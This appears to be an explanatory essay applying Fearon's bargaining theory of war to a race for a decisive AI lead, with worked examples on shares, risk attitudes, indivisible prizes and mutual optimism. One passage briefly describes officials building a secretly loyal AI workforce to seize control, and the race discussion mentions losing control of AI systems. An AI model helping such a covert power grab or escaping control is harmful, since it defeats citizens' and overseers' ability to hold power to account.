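# Why a frontrunner with a decisive AI lead might refuse to share power

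## What a decisive lead is and why refusal needs explaining

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage so large that its holder could get its way against everyone else. No country or company has one today, and researchers disagree about whether anyone ever could. The possibility matters because several American companies openly aim to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the country will get such systems significantly earlier than anyone else, partly because a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one.

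A government in that position (or a company, or a small group inside either) could bargain with the others over how to divide the future, or it could try to take all of it. Trying to take all of it is rather hard to justify, even for a frontrunner that expects to win, for a reason that political scientists worked out while trying to explain why wars happen.

### Who is ahead, and when a lead is decisive

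The *frontrunner* is the actor that is ahead in AI and expects to win if the parties strike no bargain. A *laggard* is a rival that is behind but can still impose costs, catch up or withhold cooperation. The term excludes actors that can do none of these things, because they have nothing to bargain with. Laggards can be dangerous. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) argues that states facing subjection to a rival's AI would consider sabotage and even missile strikes.

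People usually measure a lead in months, but there is more than one way to count them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a generic leader and follower, distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work completely and still be ahead. Catch-up time is shorter than calendar lag when the follower covers the same ground faster than the leader did, for instance because the leader's ideas leak to it. In that case, the six-month calendar lag at the start of the paper's scenario may give the leader much less than six months of catch-up time.

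Neither count shows whether the lead is decisive. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals combined and to keep doing so. Patell and Guest define it in nearly the same way, as the ability to secure what the holder wants "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. It differs from a head start because it lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view that the leader may reach a point beyond which it can hold its advantage forever, or even widen it.

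The advantage is also relative to rivals rather than a property of any one machine. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals who still use today's systems but not against rivals who are only slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that AI could not give anyone a decisive military advantage without undercutting the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the technology spread gradually through whole economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, the country that led its development might never gain such an advantage. Whether any real lead could meet these conditions is an open question, but a frontrunner's decision whether to bargain depends first on what it expects from its own lead.

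### Whose lead it is

Phrases like "America's lead" run together a state's lead, a company's lead and a faction's control of either.

A state has a lead when its government can direct the AI systems that provide it. Companies currently build those systems, though they often speak in national terms themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a statement on competition with China, treats the lead as one that the United States and its allies must keep, because AI will soon be able to "alter the balance of power among nations". Patell and Guest give some reasons for counting a company's lead as its government's. A government can buy what the company makes, and the US government has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million for military uses of AI. Governments and AI companies may also grow closer, and foreign governments may believe they have even if they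 haven't. Google DeepMind, a private company, built AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, and Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

The beliefs of foreign researchers are a good guide to what a rival will fear, but a poorer guide to what the frontrunner can do, because that depends on whether the frontrunner is a company or a state. If a leading company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages, but no court can do the same to a leading state. A company may therefore be able to make binding promises that its own government could not make to a foreign power, at least while the company remains weaker than that government.

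A decisive lead might also be held by a faction within a country. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this briefly in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He cites research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how the heads of an AI project, a head of state or military officials could build an AI workforce that is loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. A handful of people would then control the country's lead, and most of its citizens would be in the same position as the laggards. Fearon concludes that if AI really did confer godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, since nobody could hold even their own government to account once it had them.

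### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Benefit-sharing* means giving others money, goods or AI services without much changing who can overrule whom. Suppose the United States let hospitals in a rival country use an advanced medical model that runs on American servers. Patients there would benefit, but the United States could switch the service off at any time. *Power-sharing* means giving others control rights or capabilities that change the balance of power between giver and receiver. Giving the rival a veto over the training of the next American model would be power-sharing, because the United States could no longer train the model if the rival objected.

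A permanent share of all future AI profits falls somewhere between sharing benefits and sharing power. Money is plainly a benefit, but if the stream is large enough and the giver cannot cut it off, the receiver can use it to buy chips, engineers and weapons, and after some years may be able to refuse things it once had to accept. How much power the gift transfers depends on how large it is and how easily the giver can take it back.

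A frontrunner could also make a concession without handing anything over. Patell and Guest use *restraint* to mean a decision not to threaten the existence of other countries even when AI would make it easy. Restraint is still a possible bargain because a rival's survival is part of what is at stake, and a frontrunner that had really given up the option of destroying its rivals would hold less than everything.

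A frontrunner can be lavish with benefits and still refuse to share any power. That refusal is the one that needs explaining.

### Talk of a single winner

Leaders speak as though AI had room for only one winner. On 23 July 2026, at an Environmental Protection Agency event about electricity for data centres, President Donald Trump told executives and governors that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period" (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA*, 2026). He also said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and repeated a saying that whoever comes second in AI will be "second overall". By September he had dropped the "probably" when a journalist in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports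 his answer that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins".

In the July speech, Trump also said he had discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Beijing and expected to discuss it again when Xi came to Washington, so his remarks are not evidence of a refusal to bargain. They do express a belief that the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Someone who believes that, and who also believes they are well ahead, seems to have little reason to offer anyone anything.

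### Fearon's bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting a war. Whatever settlement the war ends in, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. To explain a war between rational states, one therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching that agreement. It isn't enough to show that one side expected to gain by fighting.

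The argument takes a few lines of algebra.

1. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. (Fearon suggests thinking of territory.) If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x.
2. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything. Otherwise B takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both in the same units as the prize.
3. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A on average. For B it is worth 1 − p − cB.
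4. A prefers a settlement to fighting whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which comes to the same thing as x being less than p + cB.
5. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to fighting.

That interval is the *bargaining range*. Its ends mark each side's *reservation share*, the smallest share that side would accept instead of refusing to bargain. A's is p − cA, and B's is what remains when A gets p + cB. Because cA and cB are both positive, the lower end is below the upper end, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer to refusing.

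Fearon illustrates this with two parties who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. A fight is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The costs in the formulas are relative to what is at stake, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if a war between them would destroy very little.

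Now suppose A is a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.05. Fighting is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to A and 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the laggard, so the bargaining range for A's share is 0.85 to 0.95. If A gets 0.90 and the laggard gets 0.10, each gets 0.05 more than it could expect from fighting. Together, these gains equal the tenth of the prize that a fight would destroy.

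Even when the frontrunner is certain to win (p = 1), there is still a range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fighting is worth only 0.95 to the frontrunner because it would lose 0.05 in the fight itself. The laggard would accept almost nothing, since it expects to be defeated and to suffer losses from the fight as well. Any deal that leaves the laggard a share smaller than 0.05 is therefore better for both than fighting, because the frontrunner gives up less than it would lose in the fight.

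So confidence shifts the range of acceptable deals in the frontrunner's favour but doesn't eliminate it. A confident frontrunner should demand most of the prize, but confidence alone gives it no reason to refuse to deal, though an outside observer could easily confuse the two. In the worked case, a frontrunner that insists on 0.94 is bargaining very hard, but a sensible laggard would accept. Rejecting a laggard's demand for 0.30 is also unsurprising, since the remaining 0.70 is less than the frontrunner expects from fighting. Refusal is puzzling when the frontrunner could have had 0.94 through a deal but fights for an expected 0.85 instead.

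The frontrunner here expects a large net benefit from fighting, 0.85 of everything at stake, but it still has to compare that with what a deal would bring. So war also can't be explained just by each side expecting the benefits of fighting to outweigh the costs, which Fearon calls perhaps the most common informal explanation.

### What counts as fighting

Fearon was writing about wars. In a contest over AI, "fighting" has to cover whatever the sides do when they haven't reached a bargain, and much of that doesn't involve armed force.

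A frontrunner that refuses to share power usually keeps racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help states verify AI agreements, describes the choice in a way that fits Fearon's formulas almost unchanged. Two states or blocs can cooperate and roughly preserve the present balance of power, or they can race. Either may win a race, but there is a significant risk of an outcome that badly harms both, such as a great-power war, a catastrophic misuse of AI or the loss of control over the AI systems. A race is therefore a costly lottery even if neither side attacks the other.

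It is worth seeing where the cost falls. Suppose racing carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and costs nothing otherwise. The frontrunner's expected winnings drop from 0.90 to 0.855. The laggard's drop from 0.10 to 0.095. Nine tenths of the loss lands on the party that was going to win, simply because it had more to lose. (If disaster is worse than merely losing the race, as it would be for anyone it killed, both costs go up, and the laggard's share of them grows.)

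A frontrunner could also win and then dictate terms without a war. Patell and Guest suggest that sole possession of very capable AI might allow new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks and finely tailored influence operations. This counts as winning in the model, where the victor picks its favourite outcome. But rivals may see the victory coming and act before it is complete. Patell and Guest worry about *preventive attack*, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. They think that such a war with a near-equal would probably bring the United States extremely heavy losses, even if it stood a good chance of winning. The frontrunner has to weigh that risk even if it hopes to win without bloodshed.

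### Where the argument can fail

The algebra implies that frontrunners would always make a deal if its assumptions held. Fearon lists three: there is one true probability of victory and both sides know that there is, neither side likes to gamble, and the prize is divisible. The algebra also assumes that the parties will keep to the agreed terms, which Fearon covers separately under *commitment problems*. Fearon also treats each side as a single actor that bears its own costs. Each reason a frontrunner might have for refusing involves the failure of one of these assumptions.

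Overconfidence violates the assumption that the two sides agree on each one's chance of winning. If their estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, which is called *mutual optimism*, the range of deals both would accept shrinks and may vanish.

Low costs are harder to classify. When the people who decide on war don't bear its costs, the single-actor assumption fails. Fearon sets aside leaders who collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, but thinks the mechanism very important in practice. If a leader in the worked case personally bears no costs, so that cA is zero, the range still runs from 0.90 to 0.95, because the laggard has costs too. Small costs leave a narrow range, in which a slight misjudgement by either side can prevent a deal. The range closes only when both sides' costs shrink towards zero. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*,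 which applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems, sets aside extreme gaps in power for this reason, using the example of people who step on anthills, who bear no costs and to whom the model doesn't apply.

A frontrunner may also value any share so little compared with victory that it prefers to gamble on winning everything. So far the example has treated half the prize as worth half as much as the whole. Suppose instead that the frontrunner values a share x at x², so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. Fighting is still worth 0.85, but the smallest share the frontrunner will accept rises from 0.85 to about 0.92. If it values a share at x⁴, which makes half the prize worth a sixteenth of the whole, it needs about 0.96. The laggard will never concede more than 0.95, so no deal is possible. A cautious frontrunner that values a share at the square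 root of x would accept about 0.72.

Fearon doubts that many leaders have such a taste for risk, though Hitler may have, since it resembles a compulsive gambler's and tends to end in ruin. This seems right for territory but less clearly so for AI, because a frontrunner can have the same preferences without a gambler's temperament. It only needs to think that having half the say over the future is worth much less than half as much as having all of it.

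Or the frontrunner may think that the prize can't be divided, which is roughly what "whoever wins AI wins" means. Control over the most capable systems looks a bit like a throne, and by definition only one actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize could make war rational, but gives reasons to doubt that such prizes are common. States can compensate each other with something else. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have alternated. Presumably nobody thought to propose this, and no court or public in Europe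 would have accepted it.

Fearon concludes that when a prize seems indivisible, the obstacle is usually domestic politics or similar pressures rather than the prize itself. It seems fair to suspect the same of AI. The right to train the next model, the right to block certain uses of it and the income from it are separate, so a frontrunner could keep some and give up others. It could even offer a lottery with the same nine-to-one odds as the race, which would save both sides the cost of racing. No government would accept that lottery, but the reasons would be voters, generals and pride rather than any difficulty in dividing the prize.

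The lottery also depends on enforcement, because a frontrunner that lost the draw would still have the stronger AI and nobody could make it hand over the prize. An ordinary settlement at 0.90 has the same weakness if the laggard expects the frontrunner to take the other 0.10 once its lead has grown. Fearon thought only two things could readily bring rational, unified states to war despite the bargaining range: promises that one side will later gain by breaking, and private information that each side has an incentive to misrepresent.

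## How large a share a bargain would offer

A frontrunner may turn down a bargain because the share on offer looks too small. It may object that a fair division would give it far less than it expects to win. That objection is fairly easy to answer. It may also object that even a division reflecting its strength would leave it barely better off than refusing. This one is harder to answer because it is correct for some frontrunners.

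### Shares by headcount and shares by power

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would get 4% of the control over advanced AI if all countries divided it equally per head. The frontrunner in the earlier worked case expected to get 0.85 of everything by fighting, even after subtracting what it would lose in the fight. It would accept 4% instead only if it thought that share of the future was nearly as good as all of it. A company with 8,000 employees would get only about a millionth, since that is its share of humanity.

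An equal split is a rather unlikely offer, though. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay about how groups with different values might share the future, Tomasik (2013) argues that power determines how much each side gets from a compromise. He scores each side's outcome from 0 if it loses the race to control the future to 100 if it wins. A side that would win with probability p expects 100p from carrying on, so it will reject any compromise worth less than that. A frontrunner with a 0.9 chance of winning therefore needs at least 90, if carrying on has no drawback besides the risk of losing.

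The share a side should accept depends on its chance of eventually winning, so a side that expects to grow should hold out for more than its present strength would justify. Tomasik compares this to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Founders can also hold out too long. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value was lower than that.

Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right" and conflicts with the common belief that everyone deserves an equal say. An egalitarian can add that a race to build powerful AI puts everyone alive at risk, including billions of people who have no means of bargaining over it, and that a division by power gives those people nothing. Such a division also rewards whoever grabbed the most power before the talks began.

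These are good objections to the justice of the outcome, but Tomasik's claim is about what the parties would agree to, and the objections don't show that they would agree to anything else. He sees no way to avoid this outcome, though he points out that a powerful party can care about everyone equally and use its large share accordingly. That won't reassure an egalitarian much, because everyone else would then depend on the winner's goodwill.

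A frontrunner that would get 4% under an equal split has a reason to reject that split, but it could still bargain by proposing a different one.

Suppose it does, and the laggard accepts that power will decide the shares. The frontrunner can then gain at most the width of the bargaining range, cA + cB, which is 0.10 in the worked case. How much it gets depends on how the two sides bargain. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), analyses a simple case in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side offers the other exactly what fighting is worth to it and keeps everything saved by not fighting. A frontrunner in that position would gain the full 0.10. If the laggard made the offer instead, the frontrunner would do no better than by fighting.

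If each side would lose only 0.01 by fighting, the most a frontrunner can gain from a deal is 0.02. It might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth the trouble of negotiating, or the risk that the laggard will use its share to catch up. But the limit of cA + cB assumes that both sides value resources in direct proportion to their quantity and want the same things. When either assumption fails, a bargain can be worth much more, or nothing.

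### What a sure share is worth

Suppose the frontrunner has a 0.9 chance of winning everything and a 0.1 chance of getting nothing, ignoring the costs of fighting. If it values everything at 1 and nothing at 0, the gamble is worth 0.9. A guaranteed share would be equally good if the frontrunner also valued it at 0.9. The size of that share depends on how value grows with resources.

If the frontrunner has a 0.9 chance of winning everything and value grows as the square root of the share, the smallest share it would accept is 0.81, because √0.81 = 0.9. This is 0.09 less than its expected share, which it would give up to avoid the risk of losing. If value grows linearly, the smallest acceptable share is 0.9. If value grows as the square of the share, it is about 0.95. The same method gives the laggard's smallest acceptable share, starting from its 0.1 chance of winning.

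| How value grows with the share | Sure share as good as a 0.9 chance of everything | Sure share as good as a 0.1 chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| In proportion | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| As the square | 0.95 | 0.32 |

When both sides are on the square-root curve, the smallest shares they would accept add up to 0.82, which leaves 0.18 to divide even though fighting would do no damage. Fearon notes in passing that if both sides dislike risk, there are deals they prefer to war even when war does no damage. When both sides are on the squared curve, the shares add up to 1.27, which is more than the whole, so no division can satisfy them both.

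A frontrunner and a laggard with different attitudes to risk can usually still agree. If the frontrunner needs a share of 0.95 and the laggard needs 0.01, they have 0.04 left to divide. Tomasik makes the same point with insurance. An insurance company doesn't much mind the risk of a modest loss, but its customers do, so both can gain from a policy.

Claims that sharing is obviously attractive tend to assume diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. On the square-root curve, this is true by a wide margin, because a 20% chance of everything is only as good as a guaranteed 4%. A party with linear values would be indifferent, and a party on the squared curve would prefer the gamble.

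### Which values could drive a frontrunner

Some wants are satiable, meaning that limited resources can meet them almost completely. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, plus perhaps five or ten backups. Her prospects depend almost entirely on whether a compromise happens, rather than on the size of her share. Most of what citizens ask of governments today looks satiable too. They want to be safe, healthy and well off, and to see their children do well. A state that acted on those wishes would accept a share well below its chance of winning. If 1% of the resources available after an AI boom fully met those wishes, the state could even accept the 4% that an equal split would give it.

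The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* imagines that AI multiplies the world's resources 1,000-fold. It measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in a party's holdings adds one unit of value. A party that now holds half of everything would gain 3 units by keeping half of the larger total and about 3.26 by taking nine tenths of it, so the larger share adds relatively little. If a frontrunner would keep its present holdings after losing the race, then on this scale it would value a sure 47% of the enlarged total as much as a 0.9 chance of taking everything.

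But growth does this only for things that can grow, such as food, energy or medical care, which AI might multiply by 1,000. The power to overrule other people can't grow that way, because one party's gain is another's loss. The essay acknowledges that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. Its argument therefore makes a much better case for sharing benefits than for sharing power.

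Other values are linear, so twice the resources are twice as good, however much the holder already has. The usual example is a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with as many happy beings as possible. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that selfish wants can be linear too. Somebody might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival has.

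Such tastes hardly matter today, when everyone still has cheaper wants to satisfy. They could matter a lot to someone millions of times richer, because once satiable wants are met, further wealth goes to whichever want is slowest to satisfy. That wealth wouldn't necessarily go to good causes. Billionaires now own about $16 trillion, by Forethought's estimate. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds that people with satiable wants may sell most of what they own, especially distant resources that carry some risk, to people with linear ones. A frontrunner may therefore be easier to satisfy with a modest share before it becomes enormously rich than afterwards.

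Companies may value money almost linearly, because their shareholders usually own pieces of many other firms and so have little reason to want any one of them to avoid risk. Managers and employees can't spread their careers in the same way, so they have more reason to avoid staking the whole company on a race. Some AI companies also have founders with strong views about what the future should contain, and the founders' values may matter more than the shareholders'.

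With increasing returns, each additional unit of resources is worth more than the one before. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows as the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, this person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all of it, worth M²/2 on average, to a guaranteed half, worth M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises some caution about assuming so.

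Preferences that place most of the value on the last share of power may be rare among people with theories about giant brains, but they can also come from more ordinary aims. A state whose overriding aim is that no rival should ever be able to destroy it may gain little by going from half of the world's military power to three quarters, if the rival's last quarter includes enough missiles. The gain comes only when the rival has nothing left that could get through. An ideologue who can't tolerate unbelievers anywhere is in a similar position, since converting 95% of the world still counts as failure.

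The desire for security can also make a frontrunner easy to satisfy. If a modest arsenal reliably deters attack, a state with a modest share has nearly all the safety it wants and can be generous with the rest. Much therefore depends on whether advanced technology makes defence easy. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* asserts that it can, and that one party's large holdings need not threaten another's safety, but leaves the argument for elsewhere. A frontrunner that doubts these claims has a coherent reason to want everything, even if it has no taste for conquest or odd theory of value.

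### When trade makes a share worth more

Real parties want different things, and each can give up what it cares about least. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the prize as a single good that both sides want.

Tomasik illustrates this with deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If the two sides have equal chances of winning control of the future, each expects a value of 50 out of 100 from fighting for it. They could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. The ecologists would keep the majestic animals and some of everything else, which they might value at about 60. The welfarists would also get 60, so both sides would do better than by fighting.

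He then considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20%. He assumes that if the welfarists get a value of W, the ecologists can get at most 100 − W²/100. The ecologists therefore give up very little when they make small concessions, but each further concession takes more from them. He chooses a division using the economist John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect from a fight. With odds of 90 to 10, the same formulas give about 95 and 22.

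A frontrunner with a 0.9 chance would thus gain about 5 points from trade, on top of anything it saves by avoiding a conflict. That is as much as it gained from splitting the savings evenly in the worked case. The laggard would gain more, about 12 points, but the frontrunner has no reason to mind unless it cares about being ahead for its own sake.

The gains are much larger when the two sides want almost entirely different things. Forethought imagines a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar sort of utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wants, even if one were far weaker than the other.

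By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars, and the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies it belongs to, has about 200 trillion. A frontrunner that wanted the whole supercluster could leave the Milky Way to everyone else and give up at most 0.2% of the stars. This somewhat weakens the egalitarian objection, because a group with a tiny fraction of the resources might still get nearly all it hoped for. However, the group would still be at the mercy of whoever held the rest.

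Trade does much less for two parties that both value resources linearly and want the same ones. Suppose one wants to turn all available matter into paperclips and the other into staples. If the frontrunner wants paperclips and has a 0.9 chance of winning, a power-weighted deal gives it nine tenths of the matter, the same as it would expect on average from a costless race. Such parties can sometimes find a hybrid that serves both, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought calculates that even a nearly perfect hybrid can only double each side's value if the two start with equal shares. A frontrunner that already expects nine tenths can gain at most about 11%, by going from 0.9 to 1, while the laggard could go from 0.1 to 1, a tenfold increase.

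Good hybrids are also hard to find when each side has particular ideas about the best use of matter. This can make it harder to trade with someone whose views are close to one's own. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. Two states that both want to lead the world, and disagree mainly about which of them should, seem to be in a similar position.

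Forethought does identify one way for linear parties to gain a lot. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and want to fill it with copies of themselves. They also all value some common good, such as flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. If they all use their galaxies for the common good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better than what they had before.

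With only two parties, however, a deal of this kind works only if each values the common good more than half as much as its own favourite project. It therefore offers little to a frontrunner facing a single rival. It could work much better among the many citizens of a country whose government answered to all of them.

Bargaining partners can also make threats, which may reduce what a share is worth. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Such threats are most dangerous for people who weigh harms more heavily than goods. Suppose a frontrunner counts each unit of harm as ten times as important as a unit of good. If a rival used its tenth of the world's resources entirely for harm, it would more than cancel the good that the frontrunner did with the other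 nine tenths. A frontrunner with such values has a serious reason not to let anyone else use resources freely, or at least to insist on enforceable terms that rule out using them for harm.

### Sacred values and undivided control

Tomasik describes research on *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods. Offering money for a sacred value tends to make people less willing to compromise, perhaps because they take the offer as an insult. Familiar examples are abortion and holy sites, but a modern technology can become sacred too, as Iran's nuclear programme did, and there seems to be no reason why leadership in AI couldn't.

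A rival that offered such a frontrunner a larger share of the profits might only harden its refusal. Tomasik reports that people are more willing to give up one sacred value for another than for money, so a bargain might have to offer something other than money. A government that sees its AI lead as a guarantee that its way of life will survive might take a formal promise to respect that way of life more seriously than a trillion dollars, though it might not believe the promise.

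A related claim is that supreme control can't be shared because only one actor can be supreme. How much this matters depends on how the parties would share control. If they decide everything together by majority vote, control is all or nothing, because a party with 51% of the votes decides everything and a party with 49% decides nothing. A frontrunner would gladly accept 90% of the votes, but the laggard would then have no reason to sign. If each party instead controls its own territory, data centres and weapons, and can veto a short list of dangerous projects, neither is supreme but each has a good deal of control. The parties can then adjust how much control each has almost as finely as they like.

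Fearon thought that side payments or lotteries could get round most such obstacles, but he also gives some history that helps explain why states often don't use them. Princes before the age of nationalism regularly bought, sold and carved up land, and the great powers at the Congress of Vienna traded territory far more easily than the leaders who negotiated after the First World War. The land was just as divisible in 1919, but people at home had become less willing to give it up.

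Several scholars whom Powell discusses take more seriously the idea that people can perceive an issue as indivisible. Ron Hassner argues that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible. Stacie Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim during the bargaining. If they are right, leaders who keep telling voters that AI will have a single winner may make compromise harder than the technology itself makes it.

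Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that indivisibility never explains a war by itself, even when the prize really can't be divided. If A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of the prize, then fighting is worth only p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both do better by drawing lots for the whole prize at the same odds.

The same reasoning covers a frontrunner with increasing returns. On the squared curve, it turns down any sure share below 0.95 when fighting wastes nothing, because it would rather gamble on getting everything. A lottery with a 0.9 chance of everything offers the same gamble without the fight, so even this frontrunner should prefer the lottery if fighting wastes anything.

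Powell concludes that the obstacle in all these cases is that the loser may not honour the result. He compares this to a business dispute between two firms that expect the same odds in court and in arbitration. They will choose arbitration because it is cheaper, but only if it is binding. If the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway, neither firm gains much from arbitration.

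## Overconfidence about winning

Fearon's argument that some deal always beats fighting assumes that the two sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose they disagree, and the frontrunner puts its own chance at pA while the laggard puts its own at pB.

1. The frontrunner accepts any share of at least pA − cA.
2. The laggard insists on at least pB − cB for itself, so the most it will concede to the frontrunner is 1 − pB + cB.
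3. A deal therefore exists only if pA − cA is no greater than 1 − pB + cB, or in other words if pA + pB is no greater than 1 + cA + cB.

If the two estimates add up to more than that, the sides are deadlocked.

If fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.05, a deal is possible only when their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than 1.10. A frontrunner that believes it has a 0.99 chance of winning needs a share of at least 0.94. A laggard that puts its own chance at 0.10 will concede up to 0.95, so a deal is still barely possible. A laggard that puts its chance at 0.20 will concede no more than 0.85, which rules out a deal. Mutual optimism only requires that the two estimates be inconsistent with each other, so it can occur even when the laggard expects to lose four times out of five.

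The condition for a deal does not depend on the frontrunner's true chance of victory. If both sides believe that chance is 0.99 when it is really 0.60, they can still reach a deal, but the laggard gets less than it could have got. One side's error blocks a deal only when it makes the two sides' estimates differ by more than their combined losses from fighting.

Overconfidence does less harm when a frontrunner really is far ahead than when it mistakes a modest lead for a decisive one. If its true chance of winning is 0.90, it can't overestimate that chance by more than 0.10. Even if it felt certain of victory, it would accept a share of 0.95, which a well-informed laggard would concede. But if its true chance is 0.60 and it believes 0.90, it will demand at least 0.85 from a laggard that will rightly concede no more than 0.65.

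### Whether rational rivals can both be optimistic

Fearon argues that the two sides don't simply share what they know about their strength because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A laggard with a secret weapon would want the frontrunner to know about it, so that it could get better terms, but a laggard without one would want the frontrunner to believe it had one. The frontrunner therefore has to discount both claims, even the true one. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives an example of such a bluff. The Soviet Union reportedly had the same fighter planes fly over a military parade, loop round out of sight and fly over again.

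Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that private information isn't enough. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1, the player with the lower number loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody gains or loses anything.

Suppose Alice rolls a 4, which beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. She should still decline to play, because Bob won't agree with a 3 or less. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, and the best she can hope for is a tie. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. Anyone who still agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 should decline too. That leaves only the 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever plays, whatever they roll.

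The general proof works in a similar way. Averaged over all the situations in which two states would end up at war, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of a settlement. For both to prefer fighting, each state's average chance of winning would have to exceed its average settlement share by enough to cover its costs of war. This is impossible because the two chances and the two shares have the same total. Each side should realise that an opponent willing to fight probably has a good roll.

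Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires both sides to stand firm, that either can choose a settlement instead, and that both know when a war is about to start. They also assume that the two sides began with the same beliefs and differ only because they have since learned different things. Their result still holds with some irrationality, such as leaders who ignore bad news or miss what a rival's silence implies. It can fail if a leader has ruled out what is true, or if the two sides started with different beliefs that no information explains.

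In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that this model lets one side impose peace on terms that the other finds worse than war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.25 by fighting, so that a war is worth 0.25 to each. If the settlement gives one side 0.80 and the other 0.20, the second side would rather fight. In the model it can't, because the first side can prevent war simply by choosing to negotiate. A real state in the second side's position could attack.

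In one account, optimism leads to war because the frontrunner gambles on how much to offer. Suppose the frontrunner doesn't know whether the laggard's chance of winning is 0.10 or 0.20, though the laggard does. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 of what is at stake. A laggard with a 0.10 chance would therefore accept a share of 0.05, while one with a 0.20 chance would need 0.15. The frontrunner can make only one offer, and if the laggard refuses, they fight.

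- If it offers 0.15, either laggard accepts and the frontrunner keeps 0.85.
- If it offers 0.05, it keeps 0.95 when the laggard is weak. When the laggard is strong, it has to fight, which is worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

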